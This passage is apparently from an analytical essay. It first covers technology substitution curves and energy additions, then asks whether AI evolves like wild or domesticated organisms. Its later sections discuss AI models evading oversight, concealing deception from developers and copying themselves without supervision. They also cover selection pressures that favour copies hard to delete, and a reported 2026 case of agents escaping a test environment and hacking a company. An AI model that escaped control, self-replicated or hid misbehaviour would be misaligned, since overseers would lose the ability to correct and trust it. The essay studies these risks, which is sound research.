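Here t₀ is the time when the two shares are equal, and s is the rate at which the ratio of new to old grows. The same compound growth lets a slightly faster-breeding variant take over a population. Plotted against time, f forms an S-curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and flattens out near 100%.

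Suppose a new product's market share grows from 1% to 10% in ten years. Its ratio to the old product rises from 1:99 to 1:9, an elevenfold increase, so s is ln(11)/10, or about 0.24 a year. If s stays the same, the new product reaches half the market about 19 years from the start, 90% after 28 and 99% after 38.

Fisher and Pry reported that the curve fitted a wide variety of past substitutions remarkably well. Their examples included synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber and margarine replacing butter, but neither substitution was completed. Natural rubber's market share fell to about a third by the late 1970s but has since recovered to nearly half, partly because it suits radial and aircraft tyres. Americans have eaten more butter than margarine since the mid-2000s. A curve that fits a substitution well for decades can therefore still give the wrong outcome.

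Like the formula for competing populations, this one gives only shares, not how much of the old product people use. If the whole market grows at a rate g, use of the old product grows at the rate

g − sf

This stays positive until f reaches g/s. In the example, if the market grows by 6% a year, sales of the old product keep rising until the new one has a quarter of the market, which takes almost 15 years. By then the old product's share has dropped from 99% to 75%, but its sales are up by more than three quarters, and they fall after that. If the market grew faster than s, the old product's sales would never fall, even as its share approached zero.

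### Fuels that added to one another

Energy is the most important case of older technologies growing alongside newer ones. In 1977 the American president Jimmy Carter described past transitions from wood to coal and then to oil and gas, and called for a third to solar power and energy saving. His history is roughly right about each fuel's share of total energy use, but the sociologists Richard York and Shannon Bell (2019), in *Energy Transitions or Additions?*, pointed out that use of the older fuels generally kept growing after newer ones had overtaken them. They called these changes energy additions, and argued that building renewable power would not by itself get rid of fossil fuels.

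The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz makes the same case in his book *More and More and More*. People now cut about 2 billion cubic metres of wood a year for fuel, three times as much as a century ago. In 2019 wood supplied twice as much energy as nuclear power, and twice as much as wind and solar power combined. Of all the coal ever mined, 95% was mined after 1900, when the supposed age of coal was well advanced.

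Growth in total demand partly explains why use of an older fuel can rise while its share of the market falls. A fuel that took a century to go from 10% to 90% of the market would have an s of about 4.4% a year. If total demand grew by 2% a year, use of the older fuel would keep rising until the newer one had about 45% of the market.

Fressoz adds that the fuels depend on one another. Coal miners held up their tunnel roofs with timber, which they had to keep replacing. In the CNRS News interview *The myth of energy transition* (2025), he says that British mines in the early twentieth century used 3 to 4.5 million cubic metres of timber a year. A century earlier the whole country had burned 3.6 million cubic metres of firewood. Oil in turn increased the demand for coal, because cars and oil wells need steel, and steelmakers burned about a billion tonnes of coal in 2020. In the competition equations,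 this would be a negative β, as in the first days of Gause's experiment, when one species briefly helped the other to grow. Robinson, in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change*, calls simple competitive models misleading because technologies also help one another develop.

*Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (2026), Jacobin's critical review of Fressoz's book, objects that the book has many facts but little theory. Without a theory, it is hard to say when a new energy source will replace an old one instead of adding to it. Fressoz denies that the past shows a transition is impossible.

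The newest figures on coal support him so far. World demand rose by 0.3% in 2025 to a record 8.84 billion tonnes, according to the International Energy Agency's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026*. The agency expects a new record of 8.94 billion tonnes in 2026, although it had earlier forecast a small decline. War in the Middle East cut shipments of natural gas and raised its price, so power companies with spare coal plants used them more. El Niño, a recurring change in Pacific weather, also increased demand for cooling and reduced hydroelectric output.

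The analysts quoted in Grist's *Is coal really making a comeback?* think coal's comeback is temporary. The IEA expects coal demand to fall by 0.4% in 2027 if gas shipments recover. According to Down To Earth's *COP31*, coal demand peaks around 2030 in an IEA scenario where governments carry out the policies they have already drawn up. But the events of 2026 show that an old technology can win back users if people have kept it in working order and something goes wrong with the new one, a reversal that the substitution curve doesn't allow for.

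### Replacement within one use or one country

Fressoz's critics reply that world totals hide real replacements. Ahmed, in *The Delusion of “No Energy Transition”*, accuses him of masking rapid transitions around the world. Fressoz partly agrees, accepting that electric light made kerosene lamps obsolete, that diesel engines replaced steam engines in the 1920s and 1930s, and that the current change in electricity generation deserves to be called a transition.

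Some countries also use much less coal than they once did. Coal use in the European Union fell by 6% in 2025, and Japan Beyond Coal's *Global Energy is Shifting* reports a fall of around 40% in advanced economies since 2015. In 2025 China and India both generated less electricity from coal than the year before, the first time in half a century that both had done so in the same year. But much of India's decline came from an unusually strong monsoon, so it may not last.

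Fressoz answers that rich countries still depend on coal burned elsewhere to make the goods they import. Britain officially uses about 9 million tonnes a year. Including the coal used to make its imports would raise that to about 50 million, or to 90 million according to one study, so there is good reason to distrust national totals. But Britain burned more than 200 million tonnes a year in the mid-1950s, so even on the highest of these estimates its use has fallen by more than half.

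Whether a technology has been displaced depends on the use and the place being considered. Coal can disappear from a country's power stations while the world burns more of it than ever, much as chimpanzees have vanished from some countries and survive in others.

Whale oil is the only energy source that Fressoz says has disappeared. Kerosene took over the lamp market in the 1860s, but whaling later grew, as York described in *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales* (2017). Ships with engines could catch species too fast for sailing crews, and manufacturers turned the oil into margarine and soap. Whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the twentieth century. They stopped mainly because few whales were left and governments agreed to a ban.

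### Mechanical watches and other retreats

A technology that loses its main market may survive in a smaller one. In 1969 the Japanese company Seiko began selling a quartz wristwatch, and quartz watches soon kept better time than mechanical ones and cost much less. *Technology Reemergence* (2019), by the management scholar Ryan Raffaelli, examines what happened to the Swiss watch industry. By 1983 the industry had lost about two thirds of its jobs, and more than half of its companies had gone bankrupt.

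The Swiss makers of mechanical watches recovered by presenting their watches as works of craftsmanship and signs of status, since they could no longer claim to offer the most accurate time. They had seen from high auction prices for old watches that some buyers valued these qualities. Mechanical watches are now a minority of the watches Switzerland exports, but they bring in most of the export revenue from watches.

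When a new technology threatens a company's product, the company usually tries to improve the product or switch to the new technology. Ron Adner and Daniel Snow's *Old Technology Responses to New Technology Threats* (2010) describes another choice, which is to retreat to customers who still prefer the old product or to find a new use for it.

An older technology can retreat to a smaller market because its buyers differ in ways that nobody notices while there is only one product. For example, of 100 people who buy mechanical watches, 90 might want only to know the time, while 10 also enjoy owning a tiny machine. All 100 buy the same thing until quartz watches arrive. Then the 90 switch, and the S-curve of quartz adoption levels off at 90% instead of 100%.

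Ecologists would call the ten remaining buyers a niche, and like other niches, it may not last. British hospitals still used about 130,000 pagers in 2019, partly because pagers worked where mobile phones had no signal. Better indoor coverage could remove that advantage. Mechanical watches are safer because no improvement to a quartz watch would make it mechanical.

### The telegraph

Newer technologies left the telegraph almost no niche. Western Union, the main American telegraph company, handled about 200 million telegrams in 1929 but only about 20,000 in 2005, and it closed the service in January 2006. Customers had used telegrams to send short messages quickly over long distances. Telephones, fax machines and email did that better, and few people enjoyed telegrams enough to keep paying for them.

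Telegraphy was also hard to run on a small scale. A mechanical watch works just as well if nobody else owns one, but a telegraph company needs offices, lines and messengers in every town it serves. When the number of telegrams falls, each one has to cover a larger share of that expense, so the price goes up or the service gets worse, and more customers leave. Small animal populations can collapse in a similar way when the survivors have trouble finding mates.

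The electric telegraph had itself replaced an older network. From the 1790s France built chains of towers whose operators passed on messages by moving large wooden arms, and it closed them in the 1850s. The towers worked only in daylight and clear weather, and they had no advantage great enough to keep them open once electric lines reached the same towns.

### Do technologies ever die out?

People tend to overestimate how quickly old tools disappear because histories of technology usually focus on invention instead of use, as the British historian David Edgerton argued in *The Shock of the Old* (2006). Corrugated iron, for example, dates from the 1820s but became most important in the twentieth century, as roofing in the growing cities of poor countries. Around 2000, factories were making about 100 million bicycles a year, more than twice the number of cars. Even the German army that invaded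 the Soviet Union in 1941 relied heavily on horses. Fressoz, who began his career in Edgerton's department, thinks energy historians have the same bias towards novelty.

The writer Kevin Kelly claims in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that technologies almost never die out. He tested this on a page of farm tools from an 1890s mail-order catalogue and found that he could still buy every item new.

His claim is hard to refute, partly because one hobbyist making stone axes is enough for the stone axe to count as surviving. Whether a technology has survived also depends on how broadly one defines it. Radio amateurs still send Morse code, so telegraphy survives as a skill, but the public network of offices and messengers no longer exists in the United States. One can usually defend the claim by choosing a broad enough definition, just as an ecologist can defend competitive exclusion by looking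 harder for a difference between two niches.

Some losses are hard to reconcile with Kelly's claim that technologies survive. The Byzantine navy burned enemy ships with a liquid known as Greek fire, and nobody today knows the recipe. Napalm does the same job, but the survival of a job is different from the survival of a technology. Archaeologists have also found more than a hundred hollow, twelve-sided bronze objects from the Roman period, and nobody knows what they were for, so the technique for using them has been lost too. Losses like these can't be found by checking a mail-order catalogue from the 1890s, which lists only tools that people were still buying then.

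Kelly is probably right about most tools that people have described in print or kept in museums, but he counts a technology as surviving even if hardly anyone still uses it. By that standard, the telegram would have survived if Western Union had kept a single office open, even though its use had fallen to one ten-thousandth of its former level.

### How a displaced population differs from an old tool

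Old technologies survive because people choose and look after them. Mechanical watches do nothing to preserve themselves, and neither they nor quartz watches control watchmaking. If AI became dominant and humans survived as mechanical watches have, it would be because an AI with control over resources preferred to keep humans. The mountain gorilla's dependence on guards and tourists is a closer parallel than anything in the history of technology. Unlike watches, people can feed and defend themselves, as long as they have the land and energy to do so.

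A tool also needs no income while it is out of use. Someone can leave a watch in a drawer for thirty years, and a power company can keep an idle coal plant for the next gas shortage at modest expense. A person who has lost a livelihood can't wait that long for demand to return, because they have to pay for food and housing every week.

The people who work with an old technology can therefore fare much worse than the technology itself. Britain had around 240,000 hand-loom cotton weavers in the 1820s, but only a few thousand by the 1860s, after power looms had spread. In India, a 2019–20 census still counted about 3.5 million people working with hand looms. The hand loom's survival did not help the British weavers, whose wages had collapsed long before most of them left the trade. The Swiss watch industry's recovery likewise came too late for most of the workers who lost their jobs in the 1970s.

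Finally, people can revive a technology from records. In 1975 the American owners of the Swiss watchmaker Zenith ordered it to stop making mechanical movements and get rid of the equipment. A foreman named Charles Vermot hid the plans and tools in an attic, and Zenith used them when it resumed production in the 1980s.

Reviving a technology is harder when the records are poor. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a secret nuclear warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last made in the 1980s. The government had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left, so it spent tens of millions of dollars working out how to make the material again.

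People can often reverse a mistaken decision to abandon a machine, but even excellent records would not bring back a human population. Geneticists have sequenced whole Neanderthal genomes, yet they can't produce a living Neanderthal from them, let alone a group with its own language and skills. Even if they one day could, that would not restore the people who had died. The history of technology is therefore a poor guide to what is at stake when the older form is a living population.

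## Whether AI systems evolve like wild or like domesticated organisms

For now, people decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. Hendrycks argues that selection favours AIs over humans, and he treats these decisions as a form of natural selection. Whether his conclusion follows depends on how closely selection by engineers and customers resembles selection in the wild.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

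Very different processes can meet the three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differing success. Boudry and Friederich compare these processes using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a *Darwinian space*. Its dimensions are features that evolving populations have to different degrees, such as how accurately parents pass on their traits, whether small changes in a trait usually make small differences to success, and how much success depends on an individual's own qualities rather than luck. Wild animals are typical Darwinian populations. Most computer viruses are marginal ones because they copy themselves without mutating, so no new variants arise for selection to act on.

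AI development differs from evolution in the wild in several ways. An animal inherits its genes from its parents, but engineers can borrow ideas from any system they know about, including a competitor's, or redesign a system from scratch. They also have some idea of what a change will do, and they choose which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think this last difference matters most. Even if the variants arose at random, the people choosing among them would determine which traits spread.

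Boudry and Friederich describe the evolution of AI systems as domestication, using biologists' usual test of who controls reproduction. A farmer decides which cows to breed. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard cats as only partly domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models and leaving slightly altered copies of itself, so by this test GPT-4 was fully domesticated. If AIs began copying themselves without supervision, they would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed on their own.

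Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing what he means by natural selection partway through his argument. Hendrycks shows that AI development meets the three conditions, which dog breeding also meets. But his evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes mostly from the wild, where nobody is choosing. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection still happens when humans do the choosing, but they think the resulting traits depend above all on whether humans choose.

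### What markets select for

Competition among firms could still produce something that no firm wanted. In response, Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, two other dangerous technologies that became safer despite competition. Airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely, so they publish their safety records and investigate accidents. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Critics of nuclear power once predicted that companies would cut corners to build cheap reactors, but nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy.

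These examples show that competition can reward safety when customers, regulators and courts make accidents expensive for the companies responsible. Passengers also hear about plane crashes, whereas a company may never find out that its AI misled it.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences between reactors and AI. Regulators know how reactors fail, for instance by losing coolant, and can inspect for those faults, whereas a general-purpose AI could fail in many more ways, some of which nobody has thought of. Engineers also understand AI systems much less well than reactors. They reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics, although new varieties of potato sometimes turned out to be poisonous. This is a reason to think AIs are less likely to evolve selfishness, but it doesn't show that they will be safe, since a weapon that kills exactly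 the people its makers want dead is fully domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition.

Boudry and Friederich also accept part of Hendrycks's conclusion. They would expect AIs that competed for survival over many generations without human supervision to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined millions of robots fighting for control of a walled factory where the winners could print their offspring. However, they doubt that a superintelligent AI would leave its evolution to blind selection when it could redesign itself deliberately. Such redesign would benefit humans little if the AI's goals took no account of them.

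### Programs that evolved without a breeder

In April 2026 the virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry published a warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about *evolvable AI*, systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces their abstract, which contrasts two scenarios. In a *breeder scenario*, humans set the standard of success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but Müller's team thinks the first could turn into the second much more easily.

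The best evidence about ecosystem scenarios comes from Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. He wrote a short program that copied itself, and let random errors alter the copies. The programs competed for memory and processing time, and Ray gave them no other goal. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes how some programs soon lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Other programs evolved resistance to these parasites, and then new parasites evolved that exploited the old ones. Cooperative programs also appeared, followed by cheats that exploited them. Within a few hours, evolution could make a program nearly six times as efficient.

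In another digital world, Avida, experimenters kept programs in separate blocks of memory and rewarded them for solving logic problems. Conflict between host and parasite programs led to more complex abilities. In a third simulation, parasites arose almost immediately, but they and their hosts formed moving waves that could keep both from dying out.

Tierra shows that cheating can evolve without intelligence or malice, but it shows much less about what would happen to humans, because its programs could not affect anything outside the computer. Müller's team tries to fill this gap by pointing out that AI and humans share resources. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports that the team expects any efficient self-copying system to eventually divert resources that people need to survive. This assumes that nothing stops the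 system from growing first, such as people deleting the copies.

Müller's team also cites cyanobacteria, microbes that filled the air with oxygen billions of years ago and, without any intent to harm, poisoned much of the planet for older forms of life. Some descendants of the older microbes still live where there is little oxygen, such as in mud and in animals' guts. The example shows how much damage a successful newcomer can do, but also that older forms can survive in a smaller niche.

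AI could also evolve faster than animals do, because developers can build what a system learns during use into its successors, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit his muscles. Developers can also merge two models or reuse small add-on modules that change how a model behaves. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection has less effect when lineages mix so freely. Müller's team disagrees and compares this mixing to the way bacteria share genes for antibiotic resistance. Bacteria are strong evidence for the team's view, because they evolve very well despite swapping genes. Domestication is therefore a better reason for reassurance than the mixing of lineages.

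### Breeding for intelligence

Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at opening gates. Müller's team thinks AI is different because developers are selecting for intelligence, which could help a system escape their control. Suppose a company tests 100 candidate models and keeps the ten most capable. If skill at evading oversight is unrelated to general ability, those ten will, on average, be no better at it than the other ninety. But if both depend on the same skills, the company will have selected the best evaders without testing for evasion.

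Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have selected chess programs for ability for decades without the programs becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves and has no information about its user. Language models are trained on human writing, and developers increasingly let them use browsers and other software. The chess example shows that greater ability doesn't automatically produce a drive to escape, but not that a more capable language model with such a drive would be just as easy to control.

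In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives a biological reason to doubt that language models have such a drive. Living things die unless they keep feeding and repairing themselves, and natural selection has given them preferences that help them survive. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, avoids the poison that would have killed it. A language model doesn't have to maintain itself, and its goals come from its users' prompts. *Instrumental succession* similarly warns against assuming that engineered systems will behave like evolved ones.

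Heylighen's account explains why today's models may lack a survival drive, but also suggests how later ones could acquire one. If copies of a model had to earn the money for their own computing power, and those that failed disappeared, selection would favour whatever traits helped them keep running.

Heylighen also rejects the argument that an AI would seek resources as a means to almost any other goal. He says no computer could evaluate every possible consequence of actions in the real world, so an AI could not calculate the best way to pursue a single fixed goal. But people can't do this either, and many still accumulate money and power.

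Boudry and his critics also disagree about whether AIs already deceive people. Müller's team says that they do, and that this makes it harder to select safe systems. Boudry thinks language models are mostly continuing a story, so a model produces a lie when a test puts it in a situation where a character in a novel would lie. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that deceiving a user doesn't help a deployed model spread, so the model has no stake in the lie. He also notes that companies usually retrain models that behave deceptively, which selects against deception.

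But companies can retrain only the models they catch misbehaving, so they may also select for concealment, as Hendrycks warns. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its motives to survive only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness first arose. That is a reasonable objection to some versions of the argument, but it doesn't apply to Tierra's parasites, which evolved to exploit their neighbours without starting out with any motives.

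### Many breeders and automatic breeders

Developers have released the weights of many models, so anyone can download, alter and share them. Müller's team says this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because no central authority controls the copying. Even if the original developer selected for obedience, a social media platform might select for the ability to hold users' attention, and criminals for skill at attacking computers.

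Boudry answers that dog breeding and medieval farming were decentralised too. Thousands of people with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, and he thinks variety among AI users likewise makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. If a company breeds an addictive chatbot, he would blame the company, as he would blame a tobacco company for designing addictive cigarettes.

He is right that having many human breeders is different from having none. But breeders don't always intend the traits they produce. Darwin called it *unconscious selection* when people changed a breed simply by keeping the animals they liked best. A platform that automatically promotes whichever chatbot holds people's attention longest falls somewhere between a breeder and an ecosystem, because its operators chose the goal, but perhaps nobody chose the flattery or emotional pressure that achieves it.

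The Darwin Gödel Machine, a laboratory system, raises the same difficulty. It keeps an archive of AI agents that write code, picks one, uses a language model to produce a modified version, and tests the result. Successful versions can become parents in turn, and the changes can improve the system's own ability to write code. Müller's team thinks this brings AI closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that humans chose the tests, fixing software bugs and solving programming problems. The agents also can't reproduce outside the system.

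This is still breeding if the test is who controls reproduction, although the breeder has handed the daily work to a machine. Automatic scoring is known to favour anything that raises the score, including tricks that nobody wanted. The system would become much more like an ecosystem if agents could set their own tests or keep running regardless of their scores.

### When imperfect control selects for evasion

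When farmers spray a field, the few insects that survive are often the ones that can tolerate the poison. Müller's team warns that attempts to remove self-copying AIs could select for evasion in the same way. Suppose a million unsupervised copies are running, and ten of them are a variant that is hard to detect. Each month, defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hard-to-detect ones, and each surviving copy then multiplies to ten.

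After three months, only about 2,250 copies remain, but more than half of them are hard to detect, and after another five months there are nearly 4 million. The defenders could still have won if they had learned early to delete more than 90% of the new variant each month. So control can be imperfect, but it has to improve faster than the copies adapt. Vaccination eliminated smallpox without protecting every person, though Boudry notes that smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated.

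Boudry expects some AIs to go feral eventually, through accident or malice, and agrees that they would be hard to eliminate. But he expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. His main precedent is computer viruses. Virus writers often gain a temporary advantage, and some viruses alter their own code, but defenders have always caught up before a virus infected every computer. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey.

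Computer viruses are only partly reassuring as a precedent. People write most of them, so their history mainly shows that human defenders can keep up with human attackers. A self-copying AI might be able to study its defenders and change its methods without waiting for a programmer. Parasites usually need living hosts, but an AI that could run its own power stations might not need them. Predators that people introduced to islands have often exterminated their prey.

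Boudry recognises that human hunters also drove large animals to extinction, but he thinks feral AIs would do less damage because they would have to compete with domesticated AIs that side with people. This would help only if the domesticated AIs were capable enough and stayed loyal. One reader of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* sees another reason for hope in feral dogs, which still behave more like pets than like wolves. Escaped AIs might likewise keep some of their trained obedience, though it would fade if less obedient copies spread faster.

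### Rare failures and precaution

In 2026, *PNAS* published a shorter version of Boudry's argument with a response, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding could end in disaster, because developers can only judge complex AIs by how they behave in tests. Suppose a model fails dangerously in one task out of a million. A company that ran 10,000 tests would have only a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If customers then gave the model 10 million tasks a day, it would fail this way about ten times a day.

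Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by their appearance and behaviour, without knowing anything about their genes. This shows that breeding without full understanding is normal, but it gives little reason to worry less about rare failures, because a company can put the same faulty model in millions of places at once, whereas a breeder who misjudges a dog has one dangerous dog.

The two sides also disagree about how much proof to demand before acting. Müller and colleagues invoke the *precautionary principle*, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. They want governments to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that caution also harms people. He blames it for years of opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadly fossil fuels, and for delays to vaccinations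 during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Boudry accepts that a special rule for catastrophes may be sensible, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues want broader controls, including centralised human control of all AI reproduction, which would be much harder to reconcile with open-weight models. The case for precaution is most convincing for the narrower ban, because it would deprive few people of anything useful, whereas central control over all copying would also restrict researchers and small companies.

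### Evidence that AIs can copy themselves

A person can easily copy a model's files, but to keep a population of copies going by itself, an AI would have to obtain its own weights, find and pay for computing power, and avoid removal. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested many of these skills separately with a benchmark called RepliBench. The best model did well in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but the models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication in the real world, though developers have since released much more capable models.

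In April 2026 Müller's team still said that no known agent was capable of full self-replication, according to The Brighter Side of News. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and another in which they broke into other computers and copied themselves there. Both statements can be true if "full" self-replication includes surviving for a long time without human help. Müller and colleagues agree that this copying did not result from evolution, but they think it could lead to an ecosystem scenario.

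Copying alone is not enough for evolution by selection. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* explains why with a thought experiment by the mathematician John von Neumann. He imagined a machine that builds a copy of itself from a blueprint and has an extra part with some other function. An error in the blueprint for the copying machinery usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce, but an error that affects only the extra part can be inherited, so selection can act on it.

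An AI that made only exact copies of itself would spread without evolving, as most computer viruses do. But an agent has instructions, notes and tools that can change while its weights stay the same. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its prompt, skills and memory as it works. If such an agent could also copy itself, its successors might inherit those changes.

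In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* argues that the agents were already preserving and replicating themselves in practice, whether or not they felt anything. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring system worked. The incident showed that AI agents could escape supervision, but to evolve they would also have had to leave altered copies that kept running and competed with one another.

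### Signs of a move from breeding to an ecosystem

Rana and Singh, who work in medical research in India, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between the two scenarios until they can measure it. They propose checking AI systems for five properties, each of which would look different in the two scenarios:

| Property | Under human breeding | In an ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A person or company orders each copy | Copies appear that nobody ordered |
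| Inheritance | Developers decide what new versions keep | Copies pass on changes that no developer chose |
| Variation | Developers make or approve the changes | Agents alter themselves or their successors without approval |
| Selection | Systems spread because people prefer them | Systems spread because they are hard to remove |
| Access to resources | People provide and can withdraw computing power | Agents find replacements when people cut them off |

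Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of each system's lineage, including its prompts, memory and tools, and to test that they can shut it down. They would forbid agents from acquiring computing power or deploying themselves without supervision. These rules are useful but do not yet set numerical thresholds.

Investigators could try to measure how many successors an average unsupervised copy leaves before someone removes it. Suppose 1,000 copies escape and each leaves 0.8 successors on average. The population dies out after producing about 4,000 more copies. If the average is 1.2, the twentieth generation has about 38,000 copies.

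An average below one is not completely safe, because the copies might evolve before they die out. If one new copy in 10,000 had a change that raised its average above one, the chance of at least one such copy among those 4,000 would be about one in three. An animal virus that spreads poorly between people can become more dangerous in the same way.

If the average rose from one escape to the next, the reason might be that developers had built more capable models. Lineage records would help rule that out. Selection would probably be improving the copies without a breeder if the original model had not changed, later copies were leaving more successors than earlier ones, and the later copies shared changes that no person had made.

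## Whether AI's dependence on humans would sustain coexistence

AIs that had escaped human control might still need people to repair chips, run power stations and restart them after a breakdown. Butler thought such dependence would make machines treat people kindly. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, turn his suggestion into a mathematical model and ask when natural selection would favour AIs that help people. Their working paper contains no data on real AI systems, so it can only show what would follow from Butler's premise under certain assumptions.

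### Helping people as insurance

In the model, several lineages of AI compete. Each copy either uses all its resources to make more copies or gives up a fraction, c, to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the second choice "aligned", but the term refers only to the AI's behavior, not its goals. The share of a lineage's copies that help, f, passes from one training cycle to the next.

Each cycle has a probability p of a problem that affects a whole lineage at once, such as a fault in the weights that all its copies share. People then restore some of the copies, a helpful one with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help.

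Suppose first that people target perfectly and the AIs can't repair themselves. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, which destroys it. One that always helps comes through failures well but grows slowly in between. Leaving out terms that don't depend on f, a lineage's average growth per cycle is

p ln(f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf)

Helping humans works much like an insurance premium for a lineage of AI copies, because it uses resources in every cycle but only the copies that help survive a failure. The lineage grows fastest in the long run when the share of copies that help, f, equals p/c, where p is the chance of a failure in each cycle and c is the share of a copy's resources that helping uses. If failures strike in 2% of cycles and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, selection favours lineages in which 20% of copies help. Over 50 cycles with one failure, such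 a lineage ends up about 13 times as large as one in which every copy helps.

The full result allows for mistakes and self-repair. Let hH be the number of copies that human restoration adds for each copy people choose to restore, and hA the number that the lineage can restore per copy by itself. The favoured share is then

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r, with r = 2s − 1

If the formula gives less than 0 or more than 1, the share is 0 or 1. The symbol r stands for the gap between a helpful copy's chance of restoration and a selfish one's. The second term subtracts the insurance that selfish copies get free through people's mistakes, and the third subtracts what the lineage can do for itself. With p at 0.02 and c at 0.1, the results are:

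| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-repair relative to human capacity (hA/hH) | Favoured share of helpful copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 90% | None | About 8% |
| 85% | None | 0% |
| 100% | One tenth | About 10% |
| 90% | One tenth | 0% |

Butler's argument omits a condition: AIs' need for people would protect people only if people could tell which AIs had helped them and took that into account when restoring copies. If people restored copies at random, selection would favour giving no help at all, however badly the AIs needed people, because selfish lineages would get the same support without the effort of helping.

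Even the small shares in the table depend on each copy choosing independently, so that a lineage can contain both kinds of behaviour. But copies of one model often behave alike. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider a lineage whose copies all make the same choice in each cycle, and find that selection then favours either constant help or none. With the same p and c and no self-repair, selection favours constant help only if people target with more than 99.4% accuracy.

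Rewards in normal times work much better than rescue after failures. Suppose people also give the copies they favour an extra reward, B, measured as a fraction of a copy's normal resources. When rB is at least c, selection favours help from every copy, however rare failures are. If people choose with 90% accuracy, a reward of 12.5% would be enough. This condition resembles the rule Hendrycks used to predict that AIs would favour their own relatives. But r here measures how well people choose instead of how closely two parties are related, so an AI could benefit from helping people even if it were nothing like them.

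The version with payment is also closer to how AI spreads now. Customers pay for useful systems every month, while developers' backups restore honest and dishonest copies alike. Lo and Zhao point out that no one can estimate p, because there is no series of suitable failures to estimate it from.

### How AIs could stop needing people

A lineage could spend resources on its own repair systems instead of on people. With 90% accuracy and c at 0.1, helping takes 10% of a copy's resources and raises its chance of restoration by 80 percentage points, or 8 points for each 1%. If each 1% spent on repair systems added the equivalent of 9 points, selection would favour spending nothing on people. A small improvement in repair technology could therefore suddenly end all help, even though people were choosing as carefully as before.

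Growth in the number of AIs could have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people have a fixed capacity for repairs, target them perfectly, and can at first do 100 times as much for each copy as it can do for itself. Once there are about 20 times as many copies, each one's share of human help is too small for selection to favour helping people. This applies to help that has to be divided among copies, such as spare hardware or technicians' time, but not to a software patch, which can serve a billion copies as easily as a thousand.

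### Why people may stop choosing carefully

Checking which AIs are helpful takes time and money, but people who never check may benefit just as much. For example, if careful choices lead AIs to improve public health, careless people get healthier too. Economists call such a shared benefit a public good, and people tend to contribute too little to public goods because each hopes that others will contribute instead.

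With p at 0.02, c at 0.1 and no self-repair, selection favours some help only if people's overall accuracy is above about 85.5%. If everyone who didn't choose perfectly chose at random, 71% of people would have to choose perfectly. Below that level, careful people put effort into checking for no benefit, so others have no reason to join them. Carefulness can spread once accuracy is above that level, provided careful people keep enough of the benefit for themselves.

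Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as a trait that parents pass to their children and that natural selection spreads or removes over many generations. People change their habits much faster, and they often solve such problems by paying someone to check for everyone, as cities do with restaurant inspectors. The problem is also smaller when the benefit goes mainly to the person choosing. For example, a patient choosing an AI for medical advice has a good reason to pick an honest one, whatever others do.

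### How much help people would need

Some help may not be enough to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows in each generation at the rate

g + E × [fb − (1 − f)d]

Here g is the growth rate without AI, b is the benefit from helpful activity, and d is the harm from selfish activity. E measures people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AIs per person.

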